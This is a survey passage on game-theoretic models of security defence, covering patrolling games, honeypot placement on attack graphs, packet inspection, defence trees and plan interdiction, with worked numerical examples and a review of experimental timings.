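A checkpoint stays in place for its whole shift, but a patrolling guard has to walk from one place to the next. Alpern, Morton and Papadaki (2011), in *Patrolling games*, model the site as a graph with $n$ nodes, such as the rooms of a museum. In each of $T$ periods, the guard stays put or moves to a neighbouring node. A patrol is thus a walk $w$, where $w(t)$ is the guard's position in period $t$. The attacker chooses a node $i$ and a set $I$ of $m$ consecutive periods, which is the time the attack takes. The guard's payoff is

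$$P(w,[i,I]) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w(t) = i \text{ for some } t \in I \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The game is zero-sum, and its value $V$ is the probability that the guard catches the attacker when both play as well as possible. Two simple strategies put limits on it:

$$\frac{1}{n} \le V \le \frac{m}{n}$$

The guard can guarantee the lower limit by picking a node at random and waiting there. The attacker can enforce the upper limit by fixing the time of the attack and picking the node at random, since a guard can visit at most $m$ nodes in $m$ periods.

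If a round trip passes through every room exactly once, the guard can reach the upper limit by starting at a random point on it and repeating it. In a ring of ten rooms, this catches 30 percent of attacks that take three periods. Other layouts are worse for the guard. In one example with five rooms and attacks of three periods, removing one corridor lowers the guard's chance of catching the attacker from 3/5 to 1/2.

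When a guard patrols, the rooms the guard has to walk through get extra protection. In a row of six rooms, with a patrol that repeats every five periods and an attack that takes three periods, the best patrol catches 5/11 of attacks on the rooms next to the ends and 4/11 of attacks on the other rooms. The attacker should therefore avoid the rooms next to the ends. A choke point in an attack graph also matters because of the traffic through it, but there the attacker is the one travelling, and a honeypot works because the attacker has to come to it.

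*Continuous Patrolling Games* (Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki, 2020) studies the same contest on roads and pipelines, where the attacker can strike at any point and the guard moves at a constant speed.

### Attackers who watch the patrol

The attacker in these zero-sum games doesn't see where the guard is when the attack begins, which makes a large difference. Suppose a guard patrols three rooms in a row and an attack takes two periods. The guard can choose the left or right pair of rooms at random and walk back and forth between them. This catches any attack in that pair, so the guard has at least a 1/2 chance of catching the attacker. The attacker can limit this chance to 1/2 by attacking one of the end rooms at random, because the guard can't visit both ends within two periods. The value of the game is therefore 1/2.

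If the attacker can watch the guard, it always succeeds, however the guard randomises. It waits until the guard is in one end room and starts the attack in the other. By the time the attack is over, the guard has only reached the middle. If the guard never visits either end room, both are unprotected.

In *Patrolling security games* (Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni, 2012), the attacker knows the patrolling strategy, can wait outside indefinitely, and can watch the guard's moves to choose when to attack. Each target $t$ has its own value and takes $d(t)$ turns to attack. The guard catches the attacker by visiting the target within that time.

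A guard's strategy gives the probability of each next move for every route walked so far. Such strategies quickly become too large to compute, so Basilico and colleagues mostly let the next move depend only on the guard's current position. They prove that the best strategy of this kind achieves at least half of what the best strategy with a longer memory could. In their experiments, it achieved at least 99 percent.

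A patrolling guard needs to randomise only when no fixed route returns to every target often enough to interrupt any attack there. If such a route exists, an attacker who knows it still can't succeed. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, but a program by Basilico and colleagues solved at least 90 percent of cases with up to 500 targets, in about ten seconds or less.

### The rules side by side

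| | Guards on a schedule | A patrolling guard | Honeypots |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender's strategy** | A probability for each possible schedule | A random choice of route, or a rule for the next move | The number of fakes of each host type |
| **Changes during the attack** | None | The guard keeps moving | None |
| **Main limits** | Number of guards and the schedules they can work | Travel time | Price and number of honeypots |
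| **Detection** | The attacker strikes a target that has a guard | The guard visits the target during the attack | The attacker touches a fake host |
| **Attacker's steps** | One strike | One strike, sometimes after waiting | As many as the attack graph allows |
| **What the attacker can't predict** | The schedule on the day | The guard's later moves | Which host of a type is fake |

A patrolling guard moves during the attack but doesn't react to it. In the model by Basilico and colleagues, the guard senses only the current location, so the next move can't depend on an intruder elsewhere. In the game by Durkota and colleagues, honeypots stay in place during an attack, although other models let the defender move them.

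A patrol is more likely to catch a slower attack. In the ring of ten rooms, an attack that takes six periods has a 60 percent chance of meeting the guard, compared with 30 percent for one that takes three. The honeypot game does not model time, so a slow exploit is no more likely to touch a honeypot than a fast one, though it may use more of the attacker's resources.

Patrols also keep an intruder at risk until the attack is over, because a guard who has just left a room may come back. With honeypots, all the risk from a host type comes at the first contact, so taking longer after that adds no further risk from that type.

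Neither the patrolling game nor the honeypot game gives the defender a bonus for catching an attacker. Basilico and colleagues give the defender the same payoff for a capture as for no attack, because a bonus could make the defender prefer risking an attack to having none. The honeypot game therefore leaves out one purpose of real honeypots, which is to learn about intruders.

### Two targets worth 10 and 5

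A small example shows how these rules affect the best defence. There are two targets, worth 10 and 5, and whatever the attacker gains the defender loses. One guard can protect one target, and the attacker makes a single strike without knowing where the guard is. If the guard protects the larger target with probability $q$, the attacker expects $10(1-q)$ from striking it and $5q$ from striking the smaller one. The attacker will choose whichever is higher, so the defender does best by making them equal:

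$$10(1-q) = 5q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac23$$

The average loss is then 10/3, or about 3.3. If the guard always protects the larger target, the attacker strikes the smaller one and the defender loses 5. The defender would lose 10 by always protecting the smaller target.

Now the defender has one honeypot instead of a guard. The network has two real hosts of different types, one worth 10 and the other worth 5. The attacker can see the number of hosts of each type and may attack both types in turn. Attacks are free and always work on a real host, and we ignore the price of the honeypot. Without the honeypot, the defender would lose 15.

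The defender should make the honeypot imitate the larger target, worth 10, rather than the smaller one, worth 5. The attacker then takes the smaller target first, which is safe, and has a 1/2 chance of picking the real larger host over the honeypot, so the expected loss is 5 + 1/2 × 10 = 10. Starting with the larger target would gain the attacker only 1/2 × (10 + 5) = 7.5, because half the time the honeypot would end the attack before it had gained anything. If the honeypot imitates the smaller target, the attacker takes the larger one first and the expected loss is 10 + 1/2 × 5 = 12.5.

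The two games have different rules, so the losses of 3.3 and 10 don't show how much better a guard is than a honeypot. The guard stops every strike on the target they protect, while the honeypot stops only half of the first contacts with its type. The attacker in the honeypot game can also strike twice. If they could strike only once, the loss with the honeypot on the larger target would fall from 10 to 5.

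A second strike wouldn't help the attacker against the guard in this example. If the guard stays in place and a capture ends the attack, an attacker who misses the guard at the first target will meet them at the second, so the loss remains 10/3. The example leaves out the cost of a guard or a honeypot.

### When randomising helps

Randomising reduces the guard's average loss from 5, the loss under the best fixed guard, to 10/3. It doesn't help the honeypot defender, because the attacker sees the result before choosing a plan. If the defender imitates the larger target with probability $p$ and the smaller one otherwise, the average loss is $10p + 12.5(1-p)$, which is never less than the 10 lost by always imitating the larger target.

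This difference arises because the attacker can't see which target the guard is protecting, not because the guard can move. If the attacker could see this before striking, the defender would lose an average of 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 10 ≈ 6.7 with the $q = 2/3$ mixture, but only 5 by keeping the guard at the larger target.

More generally, let $q(x)$ be the probability of arrangement $x$, and let $L(x,\xi)$ be the loss when the attacker follows plan $\xi$. If the attacker wants to cause as much loss as possible, as in this example, then

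$$\max_{\xi} \sum_x q(x)\,L(x,\xi) \;\le\; \sum_x q(x)\,\max_{\xi} L(x,\xi)$$

An attacker that can't see the honeypot arrangement has to choose one plan for all the possible arrangements, while an attacker that sees it chooses the best plan for each. Randomizing the arrangement can therefore bring the expected loss below that of the best fixed arrangement only if the attacker can't see the arrangement before choosing a plan.

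Randomising also helps the honeypot defender if the attacker knows there is one honeypot but can't count the hosts of each type. The table gives the loss for each order of attack.

| | Honeypot on the larger target | Honeypot on the smaller target |
|---|---|---|
| **Larger target first** | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| **Smaller target first** | 10 | 7.5 |

If the defender imitates the larger target with probability 2/3, the average loss is about 9.2 in either order, compared with 10 for the best visible placement. The improvement is small because the attacker can still strike both targets. The defender has a similar reason to randomise when the attacker can count the hosts but is unsure which network it faces.

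Even when the attacker can see the honeypot counts, the defender still relies on chance to keep the attacker from telling which of the two hosts is fake. If the defender always gave honeypots the last network address, for example, an attacker who knew this habit could avoid them all. In practice, the defender may therefore have to randomise addresses and other details, even though the number of honeypots of each type is fixed.

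### Inspecting packets

Some games on computer networks have features of both patrolling and honeypot placement. Vaněk, Yin and colleagues (2012), in *Game-theoretic Resource Allocation for Malicious Packet Detection in Computer Networks*, study a defender who inspects some of the data packets that pass through firewalls and similar machines. Inspection delays traffic, so the defender can't check everything. At each machine $i$, the defender chooses a fraction $x_i$ of packets to inspect, subject to

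$$\sum_i x_i f_i \le B$$

Here $f_i$ is the normal traffic through the machine, and $B$ is the limit on inspections, which represents the delay the network can tolerate.

The attacker controls several entry points and can send a malicious packet from each of them at the same time, to the same target or to different ones. The network's routing rules fix the path from each entry point to each target. If inspections always recognise a malicious packet, the chance that the packet gets through along path $p$ is

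$$\prod_{i \in p} (1-x_i)$$

Two machines that each independently inspect half the traffic would let a quarter of the malicious packets through, because their chances of missing a packet multiply. In the honeypot game, the chance that an action avoids the fakes of several host types is a similar product.

The defences stay in place and the attacker comes to them, as with honeypots. But randomising helps even when the attacker knows the defender's strategy, as it does with guards. The attacker may know that a firewall inspects 80 percent of packets, but not whether it will inspect the next one. Unlike an attacker in the honeypot game, this attacker also chooses all its targets at once, so it can't change its plan after one packet fails.

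In the article's example, two entry points lead to targets worth 2 and 6. The three machines in between carry 5, 3 and 5 units of traffic, and the defender can inspect 6 of these 13 units. The attacker loses 1 for each packet that the defender detects. In Vaněk and colleagues' solution, the defender inspects none of the traffic at the first machine, 85.7 percent at the second and 68.6 percent at the third. The attacker then sends one packet to the target worth 6. It gets through with probability 0.143, so the defender loses 0.858 on average.

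However, the attacker's expected profit is only 0.001, and a small change in the inspection rates removes it. Suppose the defender inspects 86 percent of packets at the second machine and 68 percent at the third. This uses 0.86 × 3 + 0.68 × 5 = 5.98 units, within the limit. An attack on the more valuable target is now worth 6 × 0.14 − 0.86 = −0.02 to the attacker. A packet to the other target is worth 2 × 0.32 − 0.68 = −0.04, and sending packets to it from both entry points is worse. The attacker therefore does not attack and the defender loses nothing, so the published solution is not the best one.

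The game is also hard to solve exactly. Vaněk and colleagues' exact method solves a separate problem for each possible attack, and with five entry points and five targets there are already more than 7,500 attacks. Their faster approximate method took about 50 hours on a network with 2,000 machines, 200 entry points and 20 targets.

### When both sides move

In the patrolling games above, the attacker appears directly at a target. In *On Dynamic Patrolling Security Games* (Kira, Kamiyama and colleagues, 2019), the intruder walks around the facility, like the guard. At each moment the guard earns a reward that depends on both their positions. The guard tries to maximize the total reward, and the intruder tries to minimize it. The intruder therefore plans many steps, as in an attack graph, but the steps are movements in space instead of exploits that may fail.

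The main difficulty in patrolling games is the number of possible routes. A guard with three choices at each of 20 steps has about 3.5 billion routes. One way to save work is to record only how likely the guard is to make each move from each place at each step, which with 100 places takes at most 100 × 20 × 3 = 6,000 numbers. Another is to start with a few routes and add new ones only when they would benefit a player. In *Combining Compact Representation and Incremental Generation in Large Games with Sequential Strategies*, Bošanský, Jiang and colleagues (2015) combine these two approaches and find that the combination needs far fewer rounds to reach a solution in games where good play mixes many different routes.

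*Counterfactual Regret Minimization in Sequential Security Games* (Lisý, Davis and Bowling, 2016) adapts a method developed for poker. The program plays the game against itself many times and gradually shifts towards the moves that would have done better in earlier games. On two security problems, it found a near-exact equilibrium with about a fifth of the computation of the usual methods.

Bošanský and Lisý also worked on the honeypot game. The single-oracle method described earlier is a one-sided version of the approach that adds routes as needed. It adds plans only for the attacker, because the defender's placements are few enough to list in full. If the defender could also move honeypots during the attack, the number of possible plans would grow quickly on both sides.

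## Other honeypot and hardening games on graphs

In the game by Durkota and colleagues, the defender adds honeypots instead of fixing vulnerabilities, the honeypots don't move, the attack graph has AND nodes, and there is only one attacker. Other researchers have changed each of these assumptions, and doing so often changes the best defence.

### Buying countermeasures

A defence tree is an attack tree with countermeasures attached to its lowest nodes. Bistarelli, Dall’Aglio and Peretti (2006), in *Strategic games on defense trees*, use one to study the theft of a company server worth €100,000. The thief can break down the door or open it with keys, and in either case must also leave unobserved. The tree therefore has an OR node with two AND nodes beneath it. The defender can buy any combination of four countermeasures:

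| Countermeasure | Cost | Risk removed if the thief breaks the door | Risk removed if the thief has keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security door | €1,500 | 70% | 0% |
| Video surveillance | €3,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Security guard | €12,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Lock | €300 | 0% | 20% |

Without countermeasures, the expected loss is €9,000 a year from a broken door and €9,300 from keys. The defender's payoff is the loss the countermeasures prevent, minus their cost. The thief's payoff is €30,000, reduced by the same percentage as the risk, minus the cost of the attack.

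Both players choose at the same time. In equilibrium, the defender always buys the lock and adds the security door with probability 16/55, or about 0.29. The thief uses keys with probability 16/21, or about 0.76. The defender never hires the guard, who costs €12,000 and prevents less than €5,000 of loss from either attack.

The result depends on the order of play. Suppose the thief can inspect the building first. If the defender has bought the lock and the security door, the thief uses keys, and the defender's total cost is 0.8 × 9,300 + 1,800 = €9,240 a year. If the defender has bought no countermeasures, the thief breaks down the door and the cost is €9,000. Every other fixed combination costs more, so the defender does best to buy nothing. If the thief knows only the probabilities in the equilibrium mixture, the thief finds both attacks equally attractive. The defender's cost is then about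 €7,900 if the thief breaks the tie in the defender's favour.

The game treats each complete attack as a single choice, so it can't represent a thief who fails to force the door and then tries the keys. For the joint effect of several countermeasures, Bistarelli and colleagues use the percentage for the most effective one, but note that the true effect could be as large as the sum of the individual percentages.

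In later work on attack–defence trees, the players take turns. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2010) proved in *Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent* that such a tree can be converted into a win-or-lose game with alternating moves, and back. Aslanyan, Nielson and Parker added chance and a fixed order of events, so that a player's choice can depend on what has already happened.

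### Removing attack steps

In plan interdiction, the defender removes attack steps and the attacker looks for the best plan that uses only the remaining steps. *Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2013) describes each step by its preconditions and effects. A step requires all its preconditions, as an AND node does. A step can also make facts false, so the model doesn't need monotonicity. In the basic version, every step succeeds.

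The defender commits first and chooses a set of mitigations, each of which blocks certain steps. Let $D_m$ be 1 if the defender buys mitigation $m$ at cost $C_m$, and let $s_l$ be 1 if the attacker reaches goal $l$. The defender maximises

$$\sum_l V_l\,s_l - \sum_m C_m D_m$$

where $V_l$ is a negative number that represents the damage. The attacker maximises the value of its own goals minus the cost of its steps.

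The model can also handle steps that may fail, provided the attacker can retry them without limit. A step with cost $c$ and success probability $p$ takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so the program represents it as a step that always succeeds and has cost $c/p$.

In the earlier network with a database behind a web server and ten PCs, this rule raises the attacker's gain from 395, when each action allows only one attempt, to 985. The malicious website now works for certain at a cost of 2/0.8 = 2.5, and the database exploit at a cost of 5/0.4 = 12.5, so the attacker gains 1,000 − 15 = 985. If the defender blocks the malicious website, the attacker goes through the web server for 25 and still gains 962.5. The defender loses the full 1,000 in both cases. Blocking reduces this loss only if the defender blocks all three ways in or both attacks on the database, whereas a single fake database halves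 the loss in the honeypot game.

Letchford and Vorobeychik prove that the defender's problem is PSPACE-complete even if each mitigation blocks only one step, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and probably harder. Their program still solved large examples by adding attack plans only as needed, like the single-oracle method described earlier. On test problems from a 2006 planning competition, with 46 to 490 possible steps, the fastest version took 10 to 100 seconds in all but one case.

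The program did much worse when it treated the attacker's problem as a general Markov decision process, because it then had to list every state. It ran out of memory on examples with more than 16 steps. In *Plan Interdiction Games*, Vorobeychik and Pritchard (2018) later reported better methods for uncertain plans and found that patching relatively few vulnerabilities could greatly reduce a network's exposure.

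All these defenders choose a fixed set of mitigations. Letchford and Vorobeychik leave randomised mitigations to future work, although they note that randomising often gives defenders much better results in other security games.

### Fake flaws that waste the attacker's effort

Polad, Puzis and Shapira (2019), in *Attack Graph Obfuscation*, also keep the AND nodes, but their defender adds $k$ fake vulnerabilities to real machines. The attacker follows the lowest-cost plan it can see. When an exploit fails because the vulnerability is fake, the attacker realises this, keeps everything it has gained and replans. The defender tries to maximise the attacker's total cost.

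Suppose the lowest-cost real plan costs 10. The defender adds a fake flaw at the end of another route, which then appears to cost 6. The attacker spends 6 on that route and then 10 on the real plan, for a total of 16. If the two routes share steps that cost 4, the total is only 12. A fake route that appeared to cost 12 would have no effect because the attacker would never try it. The best fake flaw therefore comes late on a route that appears to cost slightly less than the real one and shares few steps with it.

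The attacker in this model never suspects that a flaw is fake before trying it and never gives up, so it always reaches the target eventually. The defender gains time and more chances to notice the intruder, but the model does not include a value for detection. An attacker who knew about the fake flaws might prefer a harder route that looked more reliable.

### When every plan is a path

Some models have no AND nodes. Their nodes are machines, each edge is an exploit that leads from one machine to the next, and an attack plan is a path from an entry point to a target. In *Honeypot Allocation Games over Attack Graphs for Cyber Deception*, Leslie, Anwar and colleagues (2021) model honeypot placement on such graphs as a zero-sum game. They solve a special case by hand and propose a faster algorithm for larger cases.

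Sayed, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks*, give a full set of rules for a similar game. The defender places up to $H$ honeypots on edges, as fake vulnerabilities, while the attacker chooses a path without seeing them. The defender's payoff is

$$\sum_{i \in \text{path}} g(i) - C_d\,n + C_a$$

Here $n$ is the number of honeypots, $C_d$ is the price of each, and $C_a$ is the attacker's cost, which grows with path length. For each machine $i$ on the path, with value $v(i)$, $g(i)$ is $\text{Cap} \times v(i)$ if the attacker meets a honeypot there and $-\text{Esc} \times v(i)$ otherwise, where Cap and Esc are fixed weights for capture and escape. The game is zero-sum, so a linear program can find the best mixed strategies.

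A honeypot in this game works much like a guard, because it catches everyone who uses its edge. In the earlier example, two targets are worth 10 and 5, one edge leads to each, and there are no costs. If Cap is 0 and Esc is 1, one honeypot has the same payoffs as one guard, so the defender should again protect the larger target with probability 2/3.

If Cap is 1 instead, the defender should protect each target with probability 1/2, and its average payoff is zero. The attacker still reaches its target half the time, but the reward for captures cancels the damage. The formula also sums value over the whole path, so an attacker who meets a honeypot early continues to collect value from later machines.

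A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the defender doesn't know about, and in this game it adds a hidden edge. In our example, a hidden edge to the larger target would let the attacker avoid the honeypot and gain 10 every time. Sayed and colleagues identify the flaws that would do the most harm by adding one hidden edge at a time while the defender keeps its old strategy.

### A target that needs two things

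Suppose an attacker needs both a password and network access to open a database. The password is in a file on a workstation, and network access comes from controlling the web server. The attacker gets the password with probability 0.5 and network access with probability 0.4, independently, and the steps cost almost nothing. A path model has one path through the workstation and another through the web server, and either is enough to open the database.

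| Defence | Chance of success if the attacker needs both | Chance of success in the path model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| One fake workstation beside the real one | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Web server patched | 0 | 0.5 |

The path model overstates the danger, which may be a safe error for a defender who only wants a warning. But it is also a poor guide to what to buy. Patching the web server stops the attack, yet it seems useless in the path model because the attacker can still go through the workstation. The fake workstation halves the real risk, but in the path model it appears to reduce the risk by only a fifth because the attacker switches to the web server.

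A modeller can fix this example by putting the two steps on a single path, so that the attacker must take them in a fixed order, as in the game by Tan and colleagues on series-parallel graphs. If the attacker can get passwords and access rights in many places and in any order, each node has to record everything the attacker already holds. The resulting state-based attack graph can grow exponentially.

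Sayed, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Honeypot Allocation for Cyber Deception in Dynamic Tactical Networks*, define both AND and OR nodes but then make every node OR, reasoning that each attacker acts alone. But a lone attacker may still need two things from different machines. A better reason to use only OR nodes is that the attacker's best path can be found quickly. If the graph has no cycles and the attacker knows the defender's probabilities, the expected payoff of a path is the sum of its edges' payoffs, so a program can find the best path by working backwards from the targets and looking at each edge once. With AND nodes, the attacker may face the NP-hard vault problem described earlier.

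Honeypot models of Active Directory, such as *Catch Me if You Can* (2023), also treat an attack as a path. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) proves that one version of the defender's placement problem is NP-hard even when the attacker takes the shortest path.

### Networks that change

In the game on tactical networks, machines may move out of range and take their connections with them. Both players can see which machines remain. Each state $s$ is therefore an attack graph, and the game moves from one state to another by chance. With $x_d$ as the probability of placement $d$ and $a$ as the attacker's path, the value of a state to the defender is

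$$V(s) = \max_x \min_a \sum_d x_d\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,d,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The next state is $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later payoffs less weight.

The players can't influence which machines leave, so the expected value of $\gamma V(s')$ is the same for every placement and every path. That term alone would never change the defender's choice. Looking ahead helps only because the immediate payoff $R$ also depends on the next network. For example, a honeypot on a link that is about to disappear may soon be useless.

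For a network of 20 machines, Sayed and colleagues needed 272 states to track every machine departure within two steps. Leaving out machines that were not on any attack path reduced this to 19. Doing the same on a network of 100 machines with two honeypots cut the running time by 44 percent. In their simulations, the attacker gained less when the defender looked ahead than when the defender planned only for the current network. They calculated each machine's chance of leaving with a formula in which valuable, well-connected machines tend to stay, rather than from records of real movements.

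### Moving honeypots while the attack is under way

A defender may also want to move honeypots as an intruder spreads from machine to machine (lateral movement). The main difficulty is that the defender doesn't know which machines the intruder already controls. Researchers model this as a partially observable stochastic game, in which the players act repeatedly and at least one of them can't see the full state.

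The defender can learn something even when no alarm goes off. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be on machine A or machine B, and the honeypot is on the link from A to the target. An intruder on A would use that link with probability 0.6 in the next round. If the honeypot stays silent, the probability that the intruder began the round on A falls from 0.5 to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 0.29$$

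The defender now has a reason to move the honeypot towards B. But an intruder who expects this might wait on A for a round, so both players have to plan for how the defender's beliefs will change.

These beliefs quickly become too large to handle. With 20 machines that the intruder may or may not control, a belief must assign a probability to each of more than a million possible states. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2019), in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, replace the full list with a shorter summary, such as the separate probability that the intruder controls each machine, which takes only 20 numbers.

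The summary leaves out whether control of one machine is correlated with control of another. The intruder might control both A and B with probability 1/2 and neither otherwise, or it might always control exactly one of them, each with probability 1/2. In both cases, the intruder controls each machine with probability 1/2. If attacking the target requires something from both machines, the intruder is ready to attack half the time in the first case and never in the second. Such a summary is therefore riskier for graphs with AND nodes than for paths.

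In *Optimal Honeypot Allocation Using Core Attack Graph in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Nguemkam, Anwar and colleagues (2024) save computation by reducing the attack graph to a smaller core before solving the game. They report that this makes larger networks manageable without lowering the quality of the solution. *Honeypot Allocation for Cyber Deception Under Uncertainty* (2022) starts with a planned placement, then moves honeypots in response to alerts, using random simulations of future moves to choose the next placement.

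Moving a honeypot also has practical drawbacks. *Cognitive Honeypots against Persistent Lateral Movement* (2020) proposes turning idle company machines into honeypots, which are harder to recognise than off-the-shelf fakes. The defender must weigh this benefit against the effort of reconfiguring machines and the risk of disrupting normal services.

### Several attackers at once

*Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Park and Dagher, 2025) studies attackers with different skills and targets. Each attacker takes the minimum-weight path that its exploits allow. The defender doesn't know the attackers' types, but learns about them from the exploits they use. If an attacker uses an exploit that only highly skilled attackers have, the defender can rule out the less skilled types for that attacker. The defender then computes a new mixed strategy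 and moves the honeypots before the next round.

The defender gains $V(v) - C_h$ for catching an attacker at machine $v$ and loses $V(v)$ if the attacker gets through there, where $C_h$ is the price of a honeypot. The value of a machine falls with its distance from each target $T$:

$$V(v) = \sum_T \alpha^{\text{distance}(v,T)} \times \text{Value}(T)$$

In the main experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.4 and a honeypot costs 3. A machine three steps from a target worth 20, and not near any other target, is therefore worth 0.4³ × 20 = 1.28. The defender loses 1.28 by missing the attacker there and gets 1.28 − 3 = −1.72 by catching them, so a honeypot on that machine leaves the defender worse off even if it is certain to work. This valuation understates the benefit of early detection, because an attacker caught three steps away also fails to reach the target worth 20.

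In a case study with 15 machines and two attackers, the defender was stopping every attack within a few rounds, but two highly skilled attackers with different targets both succeeded in the first round. With only one honeypot, the method sometimes did worse than random placement or protecting the most valuable machines. Park and Dagher attribute this to the first round, when the defender considers every attacker type equally likely.

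In experiments with two attackers, the program solved networks of up to 500 machines. It uses a separate variable for every combination of the attackers' paths, so with 20 paths each, two attackers need 400 variables and five need 3.2 million. This growth may be avoidable, because one attacker's reward doesn't depend on the paths of the others. If the defender's losses from each attacker add up, one variable for each attacker's path would be enough, and five attackers would need only 100.

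### Decoys in safety games

In a safety game, the players take turns, and the defender tries to keep the attacker out of a set of target states. *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (Kulkarni, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses such a game without costs or probabilities of success. The attacker wins by reaching a real target, and otherwise the defender wins.

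AND and OR have a different meaning here. OR applies on the attacker's turn, when a state is winning for the attacker if at least one move leads to another winning state. AND applies on the defender's turn, when every move must lead to a state that is winning for the attacker. A program can find all the attacker's winning states by starting at the targets and working backwards.

The defender can change some outcomes by placing traps, which look like ordinary states, or fake targets, which look like goals. Suppose the real target is three moves to the left and a fake target is two moves to the right. An attacker who always takes the quickest winning route goes right and is caught. A trap in the same place would not catch this attacker, who would have no reason to go there.

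Kulkarni and colleagues prove that fake targets can protect more states than traps against an attacker who always takes the quickest route, but that neither has an advantage when the players randomise. The best placement is hard to find because there are many possible combinations. If each extra decoy helps no more than it would have helped earlier, repeatedly adding the most useful decoy protects at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63 percent) of the number of states that the best placement protects.

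These results assume the attacker doesn't know decoys exist. The defender also has to avoid any move that reveals the deception before the attacker reaches a decoy. In the game by Durkota and colleagues, honeypots still work when the attacker knows how many there are.

### What each simplification buys and loses

Treating every node as an OR node or allowing unlimited retries makes the attacker look stronger, while assuming that the attacker doesn't suspect decoys makes the attacker look weaker. A model that combines both kinds of assumption gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the real damage.

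| Simplification | What it buys | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Each complete attack is one choice | A small game that standard software can solve | New plans after a failed step |
| Every step succeeds | Solutions for graphs with hundreds of steps, without monotonicity | The benefit of making an attack less likely to succeed |
| Every node is OR | A quick way to find the attacker's best path | Targets that need several things at once |
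| The game is zero-sum | A linear program instead of a harder problem | The difference between the attacker's costs and the defender's gains |
| A short summary replaces the defender's full beliefs | Moving honeypots on larger networks | Links between the machines an intruder controls |
| Players only win or lose | No need to estimate values and costs | Partial losses and the price of protection |
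| The attacker doesn't suspect decoys | Simple ways to lure the attacker | Reliable advice against an informed attacker |

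## Computer experiments on simulated networks

Durkota and colleagues tested the honeypot game on simulated networks. They measured how long the calculations take, where the honeypots go in the best plans, and how much the defender loses by using a faster method or a wrong estimate. The attacker in every experiment is a program that plays its best response, so the results describe the model rather than the behaviour of real intruders.

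### The test networks

Durkota's thesis uses five kinds of network, some of which also appear in the earlier papers:

- **Business:** a server, a firewall, a gateway for remote staff (VPN), a database and several groups of workstations.
- **Chain:** two rows of PCs, with a database at the far end from the internet.
- **Local:** a server, a database and several PCs.
- **TV:** a version of a television company's network from a Swedish defence exercise.
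- **Unstructured:** hosts that all connect directly to the internet, so breaking into one doesn't help with the others.

MulVAL generated the structure of the attack graphs, but most of the numbers are random draws or round figures. In the thesis, a database is worth 5,000, a server 2,500 and a PC 500, and a honeypot costs 2 percent of the value of the host it imitates. Success probabilities are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.2, and attack step costs from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 50. About one in six of the cost draws would be negative, which the model doesn't allow, so the program must have truncated the distribution.

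Durkota and colleagues used similar values in the GameSec paper, but drew the costs uniformly at random between 1 and 100. For the unstructured networks, they also drew the host values at random and capped the cost of each attack so that the attack was always worth trying when there were no honeypots.

Durkota chose the probabilities in the thesis so that attacks would be neither hopeless nor certain to succeed. This is sensible for comparing methods, but it favours networks where the defence makes a difference. A company whose network is already very hard to break into would gain less from honeypots than the average gain in these experiments.

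The experiments also score the plans with the same model used to produce them. The scores would be the same even if a real database were worth less than ten PCs or a real intruder could recognise the fakes. They can show that one way of calculating a plan is better than another under the model's rules, but not that a company using the plan would suffer fewer break-ins.

### How long it takes to find the attacker's plan

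Durkota and colleagues compared their planner with SPUDD, a general-purpose program that came third in its category at a 2011 planning competition. The two programs ranked above it don't guarantee the best plan for every contingency. The thesis adds results for the chain network. Times are in seconds.

| Network | Attack actions | Dedicated planner | SPUDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation and database with many flaws each | 25 | under 1 | 3 |
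| Workstation and database with many flaws each | 41 | under 1 | 3,348 |
| Local | 16 | under 1 | 1 |
| Local | 28 | 3 | 125 |
| Local | 36 | 406 | 1,951 |
| Chain | 32 | under 1 | 2,646 |
| Chain | 44 | under 1 | crashed |

The dedicated planner was faster on all the larger graphs, but on the local network it went from about 40 times faster at 28 actions to only about 5 times faster at 36. Those eight extra actions made the planner 135 times slower. At that rate, a computer twice as fast could handle only about one more action in the same time.

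The number of actions does not reliably predict difficulty. The planner took less than a second on a chain with 44 actions and almost seven minutes on a local network with 36. A third program, which converts the attack graph into a kind of decision diagram, needed 71 seconds for 16 actions on the local network and ran out of memory at 28.

Durkota and colleagues switched off the shortcuts one at a time to find out which mattered. The sibling-class theorem helped most when one machine had many flaws with the same effect, because the planner could then order them without a search. Upper and lower bounds helped most on the chain and local networks. None of the shortcuts noticeably slowed the planner.

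### How long it takes to solve the game

When the attacker knows the network, the program has to find the attacker's best plan for every placement of honeypots. Durkota and colleagues timed this for business networks with six, seven and eight host types and up to 20 honeypots. The time grew exponentially with the number of host types and the number of honeypots, although they point out that most real networks would have only a few honeypots.

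Polad and colleagues criticise Durkota and colleagues for not analysing how the method scales to larger networks. The published timings partly address this, but eight host types is still few for a company, even if each type can represent many identical machines. *Catch Me if You Can* reports placing honeypots on Active Directory graphs with up to 137,315 nodes, but it uses a simpler model in which every attack is a path.

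The game is much harder to solve when the attacker is unsure which network it faces. Durkota gave each method two hours per game and increased the numbers of host types, possible extra hosts and honeypots. The table shows how many of the games each method solved.

| Method | Games solved within two hours |
|---|---|
| Exact program | 49% |
| Commitment with signals | 88% |
| Zero-sum versions | 97% |
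| Treating the attacker as fully informed | 99% |

Durkota ran the version of the exact program that drops nearly useless attack policies. On some TV networks, dropping them cut the number of policies in one information set from 500 to 4. The largest resulting error for the defender was about 0.005 percent, far smaller than any likely error in the inputs.

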